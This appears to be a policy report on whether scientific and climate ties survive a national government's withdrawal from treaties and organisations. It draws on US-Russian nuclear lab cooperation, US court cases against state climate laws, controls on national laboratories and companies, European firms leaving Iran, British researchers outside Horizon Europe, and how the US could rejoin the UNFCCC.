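The American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories got to know each other through an official experiment that grew out of the same dispute. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled the Nevada test in an interview with Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*. At a steakhouse after the test, a Soviet scientist suggested to him that in future they should do joint science instead.

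The chance to work together came when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia inherited tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than a million kilograms of material that could fuel bombs, and a huge nuclear workforce during an economic crisis. Hecker recounts in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that in February 1992 the US and Russian governments approved visits by the directors of their weapons design laboratories. The two Russian directors went to Los Alamos and Livermore, while Hecker and John Nuckolls of Livermore went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, two formerly secret cities.

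The scientists listed joint projects, including a lot of basic research and some work on safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials in Washington refused to approve the whole list because they mainly worried that Russian experts would sell their knowledge abroad. The Russian government feared that the Americans would learn too much. It took until 1994 for Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, to let Hecker work more closely with the Russians on protecting their materials. The American government also helped pay to secure the Russian complex, through a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had pioneered.

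In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book on this cooperation, Hecker reports that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, there was no serious nuclear accident, and little material or expertise leaked out. The two sides also did joint research that neither could have done as quickly alone. American visitors found that their Russian colleagues could model implosions in three dimensions on computers that Hecker considered a thousand times worse than the American ones.

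It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the laboratories, because there is little evidence of what prevented disasters that didn't happen, and Hecker led much of the work he is assessing. He also gives much of the credit to Russian nuclear scientists, most of whom stayed in their jobs through terrible economic conditions out of patriotism. Still, the joint work on securing nuclear materials would have been very valuable if it had prevented even one theft.

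### Why trust did not save the cooperation

The cooperation had been shrinking for about a decade when the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014. Both governments then refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. Russian colleagues who were going to edit the book with Hecker withdrew but let him use the articles they had already cleared with their censors.

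Russia ended the formal programmes over the next two years, as Hecker (2016) described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In December 2014 it stopped most of the Nunn-Lugar work, including efforts to secure nuclear materials. In autumn 2016 it suspended an agreement for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. It also ended agreements on nuclear and energy research and on converting its research reactors to safer fuel. Some cooperation continued on converting Russian-designed reactors in other countries, where neither government had to open its own sites.

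Putin blamed hostile American actions. The conditions for a change of course included a smaller NATO presence in the alliance's newer member states and compensation for sanctions, neither of which a laboratory could influence.

Hecker's explanation is that the two governments had come to want different things. Washington was still willing to work on the security of Russia's nuclear complex but withheld approval for the joint science and nuclear energy projects that Moscow wanted. Moscow, in turn, no longer wanted help with security. Each government treated what the other wanted as a favour to be withheld, although in Hecker's view both countries needed both kinds of work. In the early 1990s the scientists had been able to combine the two, because basic research built the trust that later made work on security possible.

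According to Hecker, the trust survived. In 2016 the laboratories still had the right people and plenty of goodwill, and agreements the governments had signed in the previous five years gave them a legal basis for working together, so they lacked only permission. Hecker had found the Russian scientists as loyal to their country as the Americans were to theirs. This helped each side respect the other, but it also made both unlikely to defy their governments.

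The governments could also cooperate when it suited them without relying on ties between their laboratories. They worked closely together on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while their weapons scientists were unable to meet. Hecker took the deal as a hopeful sign, but it also suggests that ties between laboratories have limited influence on relations between governments.

### Either government could say no

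In all three cases the scientists needed permission from at least two governments, and any one of them could stop the work. The fusion physicists had the easiest time, because their government had left a construction project it thought too expensive but did not object to the science. It paid their salaries throughout. The seismologists had private money. The White House disliked their aims and obstructed the project, but did not ban it. The weapons scientists had the closest personal ties and the most important work, but they lost nearly all of that work once relations between their governments deteriorated.

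Private money therefore removes only one of the ways a government can stop a project. NRDC did not need money from Congress, but it still needed an American export licence, American visas and Soviet permission to switch on its instruments. A national laboratory, whether it works on plutonium or AI, is more exposed because its government can tell it to stop.

These cases probably make such cooperation look easier than it is, because projects that governments refused at the start leave fewer records than those that ran for years. The abandoned station at Obninsk is known mainly because a government itself proposed it.

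The ITPA is the most useful model for laboratories that expect their government to leave a joint project. Its founders relied on existing agreements with several partners and kept the cost low enough to fit within an ordinary research budget. This model would offer little protection against a government that objected to the science or the foreign partners, as the unused agreements between Russia and the United States show.

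## What a national government can forbid

The US government let American fusion physicists keep working with ITER's staff after the country left the project in the late 1990s. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran twenty years later, it threatened to punish foreign companies that kept trading there, and most of the large ones pulled out within months.

A government that opposes international participation needs a legal means to stop it, and these means differ mainly in who has to act first. To end a US state's tie with a foreign government, federal lawyers normally have to sue and win, and the tie continues until they do. A national laboratory needs approval before it starts working with a foreign partner, and can lose that partner if officials refuse permission or simply don't get round to granting it. A state can therefore keep its foreign ties under an indifferent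 federal government, but a laboratory may need active support.

### The limits on what states can agree

Article I of the US Constitution forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". A state may make an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power, but only with the consent of Congress. Since deciding Virginia v. Tennessee in 1893, the Supreme Court has required consent only for agreements that could increase the states' political power at the federal government's expense. The Court has not explicitly applied this test to agreements with foreign governments, but lower courts have. A literal reading would instead require Congress to approve every memorandum that California signs with a Chinese province.

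A separate rule, the foreign affairs doctrine, lets federal foreign policy override state law. Two Supreme Court cases show how it works.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that stopped state agencies buying from anyone who did business with Burma. Three months after the law took effect, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them as Burma's human rights record changed. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it prevented the president from offering Burma access to the whole American economy as a reward.

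*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a German foundation. No treaty or statute forbade California's law, but the Court ruled 5–4 that the law had to give way to the president's policy.

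Courts now apply the doctrine in two forms. Under conflict preemption, a state law yields if it clashes with an express federal foreign policy. Under field preemption, a state law can yield even without such a policy if it intrudes on the federal government's power over foreign affairs and doesn't address a traditional state responsibility.

### United States v. California

On 23 October 2019, twelve days before it gave notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the Trump administration sued California over the link between its carbon market and Québec's. Companies in either place can use the other's allowances to cover their emissions, and the two governments hold joint auctions. By early 2020 they had held 21, which raised about $12 billion for California.

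The administration's complaint argued that the link was a forbidden treaty, that it was a compact made without Congress's consent, that it broke the foreign affairs doctrine, and that it interfered with foreign commerce (Climate Litigation Database, *United States v. California*). Federal lawyers later dropped the commerce claim as largely a duplicate.

In March 2020, Judge William Shubb rejected the treaty and compact claims (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020, *Memorandum and Order Re*). He read "treaty" in the Constitution as covering only very weighty agreements, such as military alliances, shared government, transfers of sovereignty and general trading privileges. A scheme for swapping emission allowances was not nearly as weighty. The administration relied on a 2007 Supreme Court opinion that said Massachusetts cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with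 China or India, but Shubb called this a stray comment because the case did not involve a treaty.

For the compact claim, Shubb looked for four usual signs of a compact:

- the agreement takes effect only if each side acts in return
- it is limited to one region
- it sets up a joint body with regulatory powers
- no member can change or end it alone

The link between the California and Québec carbon markets had none of them. A non-profit company runs the auctions and tracks the allowances, but it cannot make policy. California had changed its own rules more than five times without consulting Québec. Ontario had already shown that leaving was easy. It joined the link in January 2018 and cancelled its carbon market that summer without notifying its partners, although the agreement committed it to try to give 12 months' notice.

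California won partly because its agreement is not binding. This is a problem for states that want to stand in for a national government, because features that would make a foreign partner trust an agreement, such as a joint regulator or a ban on leaving early, also make it look more like a compact that needs Congress's consent. A health department's membership of the WHO's outbreak network is probably safe because it too commits the state to very little.

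Shubb did not rule on the foreign affairs claim until July, when he found in a second *Memorandum and Order Re* (2020) that the link did not conflict with any express federal policy. The administration had argued that the link would help Canada meet its Paris target, but only parties to Paris can authorise transfers of emission cuts for that purpose, and neither California nor Québec is a party. The administration had also argued that the link undermined the president's plan to negotiate a better deal than Paris, but Shubb replied that wishing to negotiate did not yet amount to a policy. He also found the link entirely consistent with the aims of the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

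To win on field preemption, the administration had to show that sharing a carbon market with a foreign province went beyond traditional state responsibilities, and that the link had more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs. Shubb decided that it did go beyond those responsibilities, because the legislature had wanted the market to encourage other countries to act. (A market shared only with other American states would probably have been fine.) But the administration had no evidence of more than an incidental effect. In *Crosby*, American allies had protested, Japan and the EU had complained to the World Trade Organization, and US officials had consistently described the Massachusetts law as an obstacle. By contrast, the federal government had called California's carbon market "complementary" to its own policies in 2014 and objected only later.

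The administration filed notice of appeal in September 2020, but no appeal court ruled on the case. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warned that if the Supreme Court struck down the link, hundreds of agreements between American states or cities and foreign governments could come into doubt. California's two favourable rulings both came from one trial judge, and no other court has to follow them. A future administration could also gather better evidence.

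### The suits against New York and other states

In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to stop enforcement of state climate laws that the administration considered illegal. In the order, he objected to California's carbon market and to New York and Vermont laws that would charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. Within a month the Justice Department had sued New York, Vermont, Hawaii and Michigan.

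New York's law was the most ambitious. The state wanted to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024 to pay for adapting to climate change, but it lost twice in 2026.

On 31 August, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 Republican-led states and several industry groups that had brought their own case against New York's climate superfund law. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) explains that she relied on a 2021 appeal ruling against New York City, which had tried to make oil companies pay damages under state law. Sannes held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the superfund law for emissions in the United States. The act does not cover foreign emissions, so she used the foreign affairs doctrine to protect foreign producers, according to Hodgson Russ'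 *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*.

On 23 September, Judge Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government in its own suit and permanently blocked enforcement of the state's climate superfund law, the law blog Gravel2Gavel reported. He also found that the state had intruded on foreign affairs by trying to charge for emissions tied to foreign operations, according to Jones (2026) in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*.

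For anyone who hopes to carry on after a withdrawal, the most important argument in the New York case was about the UNFCCC. New York suggested that once the United States had decided to leave the convention, there was no federal climate diplomacy left for a state law to disrupt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Response to Defendants’ Supplemental Brief* (2026) replied that a country's foreign policy includes what it chooses not to do, and that leaving the convention reflected a deliberate national policy of deregulation, which New York's law contradicted.

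If courts accepted this argument in full, every withdrawal would implicitly ban states, at least, from carrying on. Shubb rejected a fairly similar argument about Paris in 2020. The New York rulings support the department's argument only weakly, because they concerned a law that charged companies for emissions anywhere in the world. The department's brief itself quotes the appeal court's 2021 view that states may set emission standards for polluters inside their own borders. Power-sector standards and building rules, which the U.S. Climate Alliance's plans mostly rely on, look much safer than New York's law did.

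For cars, however, the federal government has stopped regulating greenhouse gases and is also trying to stop states from doing so. In February 2026 the EPA concluded that it had no authority to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles to address global climate change, and it repealed its standards. The Justice Department maintains that the Clean Air Act forbids state vehicle standards whether or not the EPA has any.

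A federal court rejected the administration's attempt to stop Michigan from suing oil companies. Michigan had not yet filed a case, and Judge Jane Beckering found the threatened harm too speculative, according to JD Supra's *Michigan Federal Court Rejects Trump Administration Efforts to Quash Michigan State Action*. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the challenges to Vermont's law were still pending in September 2026. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Colorado case about whether state law can make oil companies pay for climate damage, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). A broad ruling for the companies could weaken other states' positions too.

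If the administration sued over the Québec link again, California would probably still win, but its case would be weaker. After February 2027, California could no longer argue that the link serves the aims of a convention to which the United States belongs. Federal officials have also been objecting for longer, which answers one of Shubb's criticisms. They would still need to show that the link hampers American diplomacy, and foreign governments seem more interested in joining such arrangements than in complaining about them.

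Lawsuits are slow. The case against California failed after nine months, and the auctions with Québec continued throughout. The Justice Department sued New York on 1 May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of New York*, and won nearly 17 months later.

Other federations let the national government act faster. In December 2020 the Australian parliament gave the foreign minister the power to cancel, without going to court first, agreements that states, local councils or public universities make with foreign governments. The following April the minister cancelled four agreements, including two that the state of Victoria had signed with China under its Belt and Road programme for overseas infrastructure. The US Congress could presumably pass a similar law, so American states' protection depends partly on Congress not doing so.

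### Laboratories that have to ask

The US Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate 16 of them. Scientists at those 16 work for a university, a company or a partnership of both, so they sound more independent than they are. The contract lists the departmental directives the operator must follow. The department can add directives without the operator's agreement, after giving it a chance to comment.

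These directives cover most of what a foreign collaboration involves:

- Staff need approval for official trips abroad.
- The laboratory has to screen foreign visitors, and for sensitive subjects or nationalities the decision can go to headquarters.
- The department must approve joint research agreements and work that outsiders pay for.
- The laboratory can spend its federal money only on work that the department has authorised.

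An official can therefore end a collaboration without proving that it is illegal, by refusing the next trip or leaving the work out of next year's programme. The operator can object, but it is a contractor and would not expect to keep its contract if it ignored its customer's instructions.

The department has used these powers mainly on security grounds. In 2019 it barred laboratory staff from recruitment schemes run by the governments of countries it considers risky, including China and Russia. In June 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House told federal agencies and their laboratories to wind down research with institutes tied to the Russian government. The agencies and laboratories could finish existing projects but not start new ones. Since April 2025 a law has kept most citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia out of the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories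 unless the department grants a waiver.

A government can also order people to stop cooperating almost as soon as it announces a withdrawal. Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on 20 January 2025. Six days later, a year before the exit was due to take effect, a senior CDC official told the agency's staff to stop working with the WHO immediately. CDC staff work directly for the government, so the agency had even less room to object than a contractor would, but a laboratory operator would probably have obeyed nearly as fast.

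### Universities and companies

A university or company can usually start a foreign collaboration without asking anyone's permission. The exceptions come from export controls, sanctions and the conditions attached to federal money.

**Export controls** cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A professor in Texas may need a licence to explain a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese doctoral student on campus, unless the student is a permanent US resident.

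The rules do not cover most university research because they exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to share. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

This exemption helps companies less, and the government can act against them quickly. On 26 August 2022 it informed the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. A general rule for the industry followed in October. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, just before companies had to start complying. That was a policy choice, and a later government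 could introduce a similar rule.

**Sanctions** are broader. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use a 1977 law to ban almost any transaction with a named person, organisation or country, including international bodies that the United States does not belong to. The law exempts the exchange of information such as books and films, but not most services. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined, and Americans who provided services to the prosecutor risked prosecution. Two American human rights workers had to stop their work with the prosecutor before they sued. In July a federal judge in Maine ruled on free speech grounds that the government could not enforce the ban against them.

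**Federal money** lets the government limit universities' international work even where it has no power to ban it. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special clearance. On 1 May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would stop making awards that passed money to foreign partners until it had a new way to track them. An American university could still work with a laboratory in Kenya or France, but somebody else had to pay for the foreign laboratory's share.

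The government can also threaten funding unrelated to the work it dislikes. In April 2025 it froze $2.2 billion of Harvard's grants within hours of the university rejecting its demands about how the university was run. A judge ruled the freeze illegal in September. A university that depends heavily on federal grants might not survive many five-month waits for a ruling, and most such universities would presumably give up one foreign partnership rather than risk a freeze.

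Foundations have little to fear from export controls or grant conditions, because they mostly send money and don't receive it from the government. Sanctions would stop them, since giving money is exactly what sanctions prohibit. Delegations to foreign conferences face even fewer obstacles. (A law of 1799, the Logan Act, forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, but prosecutors have used it only twice, most recently in 1852, and never won a conviction.)

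### How European companies left Iran

In its 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. The remaining governments wanted to preserve the deal, but Iran had little reason to stay without trade, so European companies were supposed to supply the economic benefits that the American withdrawal had put at risk.

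American primary sanctions apply to Americans and to business that passes through the United States, while secondary sanctions apply to foreigners whose business has no American connection. The United States could not fine a French company for such business with Iran, but it could shut the company out of American banks, freeze its American assets or bar it from government contracts. The administration gave companies 90 days to end some kinds of business and 180 days to end the rest, including oil purchases. The last sanctions returned on 5 November 2018.

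The French oil company Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's largest gas field. A week after Trump's announcement, it said it would leave unless it got an American waiver. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, that Americans held over 30 per cent of its shares, and that it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Peugeot, Siemens, Daimler and the shipping company Maersk also stopped or cut back their Iranian business. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft Iran's national airline had ordered.

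Suppose a company's business was worth $1 billion in Iran and $50 billion in America. Staying in Iran made financial sense only if the company thought the chance of losing its American business was below 2 per cent. Few boards would have been that confident, even if they doubted that the administration would punish a large European firm.

The EU responded with two measures. The first was its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation against earlier American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, which it extended in August 2018 to cover the renewed Iran sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws, stops European courts from enforcing American judgments based on them, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm it.

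This made leaving illegal in principle but not very costly. In Germany the maximum fine was €500,000, far less than a company would lose by giving up the American market. A company could also say that it was leaving for commercial reasons, which was difficult to disprove. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice made this defence somewhat harder. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cut off phone and internet services to an Iranian bank, and the court ruled that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to show another reason. But the court also told German judges to weigh the company's likely losses, and the Telekom group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

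The second measure was INSTEX, a payment company that France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up in January 2019 to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money into or out of Iran. For example, if a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX. A partner institution in Iran would have the Iranian importer pay the pistachio grower.

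The scheme needed roughly equal trade in both directions, and Europe was no longer buying much from Iran. It was also limited at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already exempted. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical supplies in March 2020, and its shareholders, by then ten European countries, closed it in 2023.

EU trade in goods with Iran had grown from about €8 billion in 2015 to €21 billion in 2017. It fell to about €18 billion in 2018, when the sanctions applied for only part of the year, and to €5 billion in 2019. Imports, which were mostly oil, dropped from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. Although the EU was urging companies to stay in Iran, trade in 2019 was lower than in 2015, when the EU still had its own oil embargo.

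Iran's economy was in recession by then, so American pressure may not explain the whole fall. But some of what happened is hard to explain without it. The United States temporarily exempted Italy and Greece from the oil sanctions, but their refiners stopped buying Iranian oil anyway. Even the EU's own lending arm, the European Investment Bank, declined to finance projects in Iran after the EU cleared it to do so, because it raised much of its money on international markets and feared losing access to them.

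This is the strongest counter-example to the idea that other bodies can carry on after a government leaves. European governments wanted the companies to stay and had changed the law to keep them there, but the companies left because a government that had already quit the deal threatened them. A body that wants to continue therefore has to consider every government that could hurt it, including foreign ones that may be more dangerous than its own.

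Secondary sanctions work because so many companies need dollars, American banks and American customers, and hardly any other country could use them to the same effect. They work poorly on anyone without American business to lose. Small European exporters, for example, kept up some trade with Iran, and small Chinese refineries became important buyers of its oil.

The United States has also never sanctioned foreign companies for helping to meet the Paris targets, so even a hostile exit does not always lead to such threats. It came closer in August 2025, when four members of Trump's cabinet threatened to retaliate against countries that supported a proposed UN charge on shipping emissions. In October the governments negotiating the charge voted to postpone their decision for a year.

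### Which tools work on whom

The table lists the main tools and how fast they have worked. The last column shows what would happen to each tie if the government left it alone.

| Who wants to carry on | What can stop them | How quickly it works | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states and cities | A federal lawsuit | 9 to 17 months to a ruling in the two cases above, and it may fail | The tie continues |
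| US states and cities | A new federal law or treaty | Usually months or years | The tie continues |
| Australian states and public universities | Cancellation by the foreign minister | As soon as the minister decides | Existing agreements continue |
| National laboratories | An instruction, or a refusal of travel, visitors or funds | The same day to a few weeks | Work that needs fresh approval stops |
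| Universities | A freeze on grants or new conditions | Hours to weeks | Open research continues |
| Companies with controlled technology | A letter or rule requiring an export licence | The same day for a letter, months for most rules | Exports that need a licence wait |
| Foundations | Sanctions on whoever receives the money | The same day | The tie continues |
| Foreign companies | Secondary sanctions | 90 to 180 days in Iran, though many left sooner | The tie continues |

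## Whether ties kept up make return easier

Some foreign ties survive a withdrawal because the government cannot end them or does not care enough to try. The people who keep them up often hope that they will also help the country come back. This is hard to test, partly because an easy return can mean four things:

- it takes few legal steps and needs few people's consent
- it comes soon after the exit
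- it costs little in fees, old debts or concessions
- the country soon performs as it did before it left

A return can be easy in some of these ways but not others. The United States rejoined ITER within five years, for instance, but its engineers had to work with a design that others had changed in the meantime.

### British researchers outside Horizon Europe

The best measurements come from British research. The UK took full part in Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, but became associated with its successor, Horizon Europe, only on 1 January 2024. Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 and is worth more than £80 billion. From 2021 to 2023, British groups could join consortia, in which teams from several countries apply for a grant together, but could not lead them and had to bring their own money, which the British government guaranteed. British scientists could still compete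 for the individual grants of the European Research Council (ERC), but could not hold one at a British university, so the government paid the winners instead.

The table shows the British share of all the funding awarded, from the UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024*.

| Part of the programme | Peak | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1: mostly grants to individual researchers | 21.2% (2014) | 11.0% | 14.3% |
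| Pillar 2: mostly consortia | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Pillar 3: start-ups and new technology | 16.2% (2015) | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Whole programme | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% | 9.3% |

The 2023 figures count winning applications and the 2024 figures count grants, so the two years are only roughly comparable. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) uses different data for 2023 and puts the Pillar 1 share that year at 8 per cent. The share recovered by three or six percentage points in a year, depending on the source.

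UK participation in consortia remained much further below its old level. In July 2025 the Russell Group, which represents research-intensive British universities, estimated that the UK was winning 60 to 70 per cent of the collaborative grants it used to win (Science|Business, *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*, 2025). The results for 2025 also showed the UK doing better in individual grants than in joint ones. Science|Business reported that the UK came first in funding from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for researchers to train and work abroad, and second in ERC grants. Within the Actions, it came first for fellowships, which go to individuals, but joint fourth for doctoral networks, for which several institutions apply together.

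By 2024 the share for individual grants (Pillar 1) was back to 67 per cent of its peak and the share for consortia (Pillar 2) to 46 per cent. Consortia had fallen further, however, and it is not clear that they recovered more slowly, as is commonly concluded. On the official figures, the Pillar 2 share rose by two-thirds in a year and the Pillar 1 share by less than a third.

Much of the fall also came before the UK lost any rights. British groups led 12.4 per cent of consortium projects in 2015 and 2.7 per cent in 2020, when the rules still allowed them to lead as many as they could win. The decline began around the 2016 referendum, so British groups and their partners were probably reacting to what they expected. Whether the UK is "performing as before" therefore depends a lot on the year used for comparison. Universities UK can fairly point out that the 2024 results were better than those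 from the last years of Horizon 2020, but those results were already poor.

### Lost partners or lack of time?

Consortia may be returning slowly because they take many months to assemble. The UK and the EU agreed on association only in September 2023, and some deadlines fell early in 2024, which left researchers little or no time to find partners. If this is the whole explanation, the gap will close by itself.

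Alternatively, British groups may have lost their partners. Universities UK believes both happened. Established European partners left some of its members out of applications because of the uncertainty, although the British government had guaranteed the money.

The application figures suggest that most contacts survived. In 2024, 43.1 per cent of Pillar 2 applications included a British partner, almost as many as in 2018, and the share stayed above a third throughout the UK's absence. The ties that British groups kept up may well explain why they were in so many applications, but their roles were apparently smaller. They led 5.6 per cent of the projects in 2024, less than half the share of 2015, and fewer projects had more than one British partner. British groups had mainly lost senior roles, which will probably take a few rounds of grants to win back.

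Newcastle University is an example of a tie that lasted. It worked from 2022 on an EU project to make hydrogen from dirty water, and in 2024 a follow-on project with partners in eight countries won €4 million. But Coventry University and France's atomic energy commission won €2 million in 2025 after taking part in a small grant scheme that had started only the year before. If new partners can succeed that quickly, it matters less whether a country kept its old ones. (Universities UK campaigns for association and presumably picked both examples because they went well.)

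A proper test would compare British groups that stayed in consortia between 2021 and 2023 with similar groups that dropped out. The next official figures will help a little, because the Pillar 2 share should have risen sharply in 2025 if lead time was the main problem. Complete data for that year will not exist until 2027.

Even if ties did help, the British case is unusually favourable, because the government wanted its researchers to take part and paid for them to do so. American states and laboratories that carry on against the federal government's wishes cannot expect the same funding guarantee.

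The ties also don't seem to have made the return happen sooner. The European Commission held up British association during wider disputes over relations after Brexit, as Science|Business explained. Universities across Europe campaigned for association throughout those disputes, without success. Association came after the two sides settled their dispute over Northern Ireland trade rules in early 2023.

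Returning was also expensive. The Commission estimated that the UK would pay almost €2.6 billion a year on average for Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's satellite programme. British organisations won €994 million from the 2024 calls that the official statistics cover. The UK did not have to pay for the years it missed, and it gets an automatic rebate if its researchers win much less than it pays in. *Research and innovation* (Evroux, 2026) reports that the European Parliament has expressed concern about this rebate. The British government also paid for advertising, roadshows and trips to meet possible partners, which is roughly what a country has to buy when its researchers' contacts have weakened.

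### The American return to Paris

The Paris Agreement takes effect for a new party 30 days after that party deposits its papers with the UN. No other country has to agree, and there is no entry fee, so the American coalitions could hardly have made it legally easier for the United States to rejoin in February 2021. If they helped, they helped with what the United States did after rejoining.

On 22 April 2021, two months after re-entry, the Biden administration announced a target of cutting emissions by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030. The coalitions' analysts had done much of the groundwork. The 2020 study by Hultman and colleagues, which used methods developed for America's Pledge, had estimated that emissions could fall by 49 per cent if the federal government joined in. In March 2021 Hultman's group at the University of Maryland published a paper on how the country could reach 51 per cent. Hultman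 then went to work for John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy. The White House also credited consultations with governors, mayors, businesses and researchers.

This probably saved the new administration some time and made it more confident that the target was feasible. It is unlikely to have changed the target much, since other research and campaign groups were also calling for a cut of about half, and Biden had already campaigned on carbon-free electricity by 2035, which implies steep cuts by 2030. People also moved in both directions. Gina McCarthy led the work on the target as Biden's climate adviser and joined the leadership of America Is All In only after leaving the White House.

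A target is also the quickest part of membership to restore. Biden's main climate law passed in August 2022. In 2023 the United States made its first payment to the Green Climate Fund since the Obama years, and it remained in arrears to the UN climate secretariat until 2024. The coalitions had kept analysts and state officials at work, but they could not keep these payments in the federal budget.

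Biden's own priorities explain reasonably well why he rejoined the Paris Agreement and kept the United States in the WHO but did not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over other members' territory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Withdrawing from the ‚Withdrawal Doctrine‘* (2021) listed that treaty among the agreements Trump had left. Unlike Paris, Open Skies had no coalition to keep up American participation, because no American city or foundation could carry on the flights. But Biden cancelled the first exit from the WHO on his first day in office, before any state had joined its outbreak network.

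### Getting back into the UN climate convention

The next return will take more legal steps. Only parties to the UNFCCC can join the Paris Agreement, and the United States will cease to be one on 27 February 2027. Until then, the president could revoke the withdrawal notice. The convention takes effect for a new party 90 days after it deposits its papers. A president who deposited them on 20 January 2029 could bring the country back into the convention on 20 April and into the Paris Agreement about a month later, well before that year's COP.

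This assumes that the president can act alone. There are four possible routes under American law:

- rely on the consent that the Senate gave to the convention in October 1992
- ask the Senate again, which requires two-thirds of the senators present
- ask both chambers to pass a law by simple majority, as Congress did when the country joined the WHO in 1948
- join on the president's own authority, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement

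Jean Galbraith argued for the first route in *Rejoining Treaties*, a 2020 law review article. The Senate's resolutions authorise the president to ratify a treaty and normally set no expiry date. Presidents already decide whether and when to ratify once the Senate has consented. It would also be odd if one president could single-handedly undo what two-thirds of the Senate had approved, but the next needed another two-thirds vote to restore it.

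The argument against rejoining the convention without a new Senate vote is that the Senate consented to one ratification, and the United States used that consent in 1992. Critics can add that the senators of 1992 did not know what the convention would lead to. The Senate's foreign relations committee expected a president to seek approval again before accepting binding limits on emissions, but this expectation only weakly supports the critics because the targets under the Paris Agreement are not binding.

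No court has settled the question, and American courts tend to avoid disputes between presidents and Congress about treaties. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could by himself end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Foreign governments would be unlikely to object. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that joining broke its own law only if the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. So the first route would probably work in practice, though opponents would call the return illegitimate and might use that as a reason to leave again.

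A law passed by simple majority would be safer if the president's party controlled both chambers. A new Senate vote would be the most secure route, but it would need a good number of Republican votes, and the withdrawal may have made Republicans harder to persuade. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes survey experiments showing that a withdrawal can weaken domestic support for international agreements, particularly among the leader's own supporters. Mostly Democratic coalitions are badly placed to win that support back.

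Rejoining the convention would give some protection against another quick withdrawal. The United States would again have to wait three years before giving notice, and withdrawal would take effect a year after that. If it rejoined in April 2029, it could not leave before April 2033, three months into the next presidential term.

### How often countries come back

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year (*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026). In about half the cases, the country later rejoined. The count covers formal organisations with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, so it leaves out the Paris Agreement (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exiting an international organization*, Good Authority).

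Large economies are as likely as other states to rejoin organisations they have left. They came back in 49 per cent of cases (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six of them.

| Organisation | US announces exit | US returns | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
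| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and science body | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
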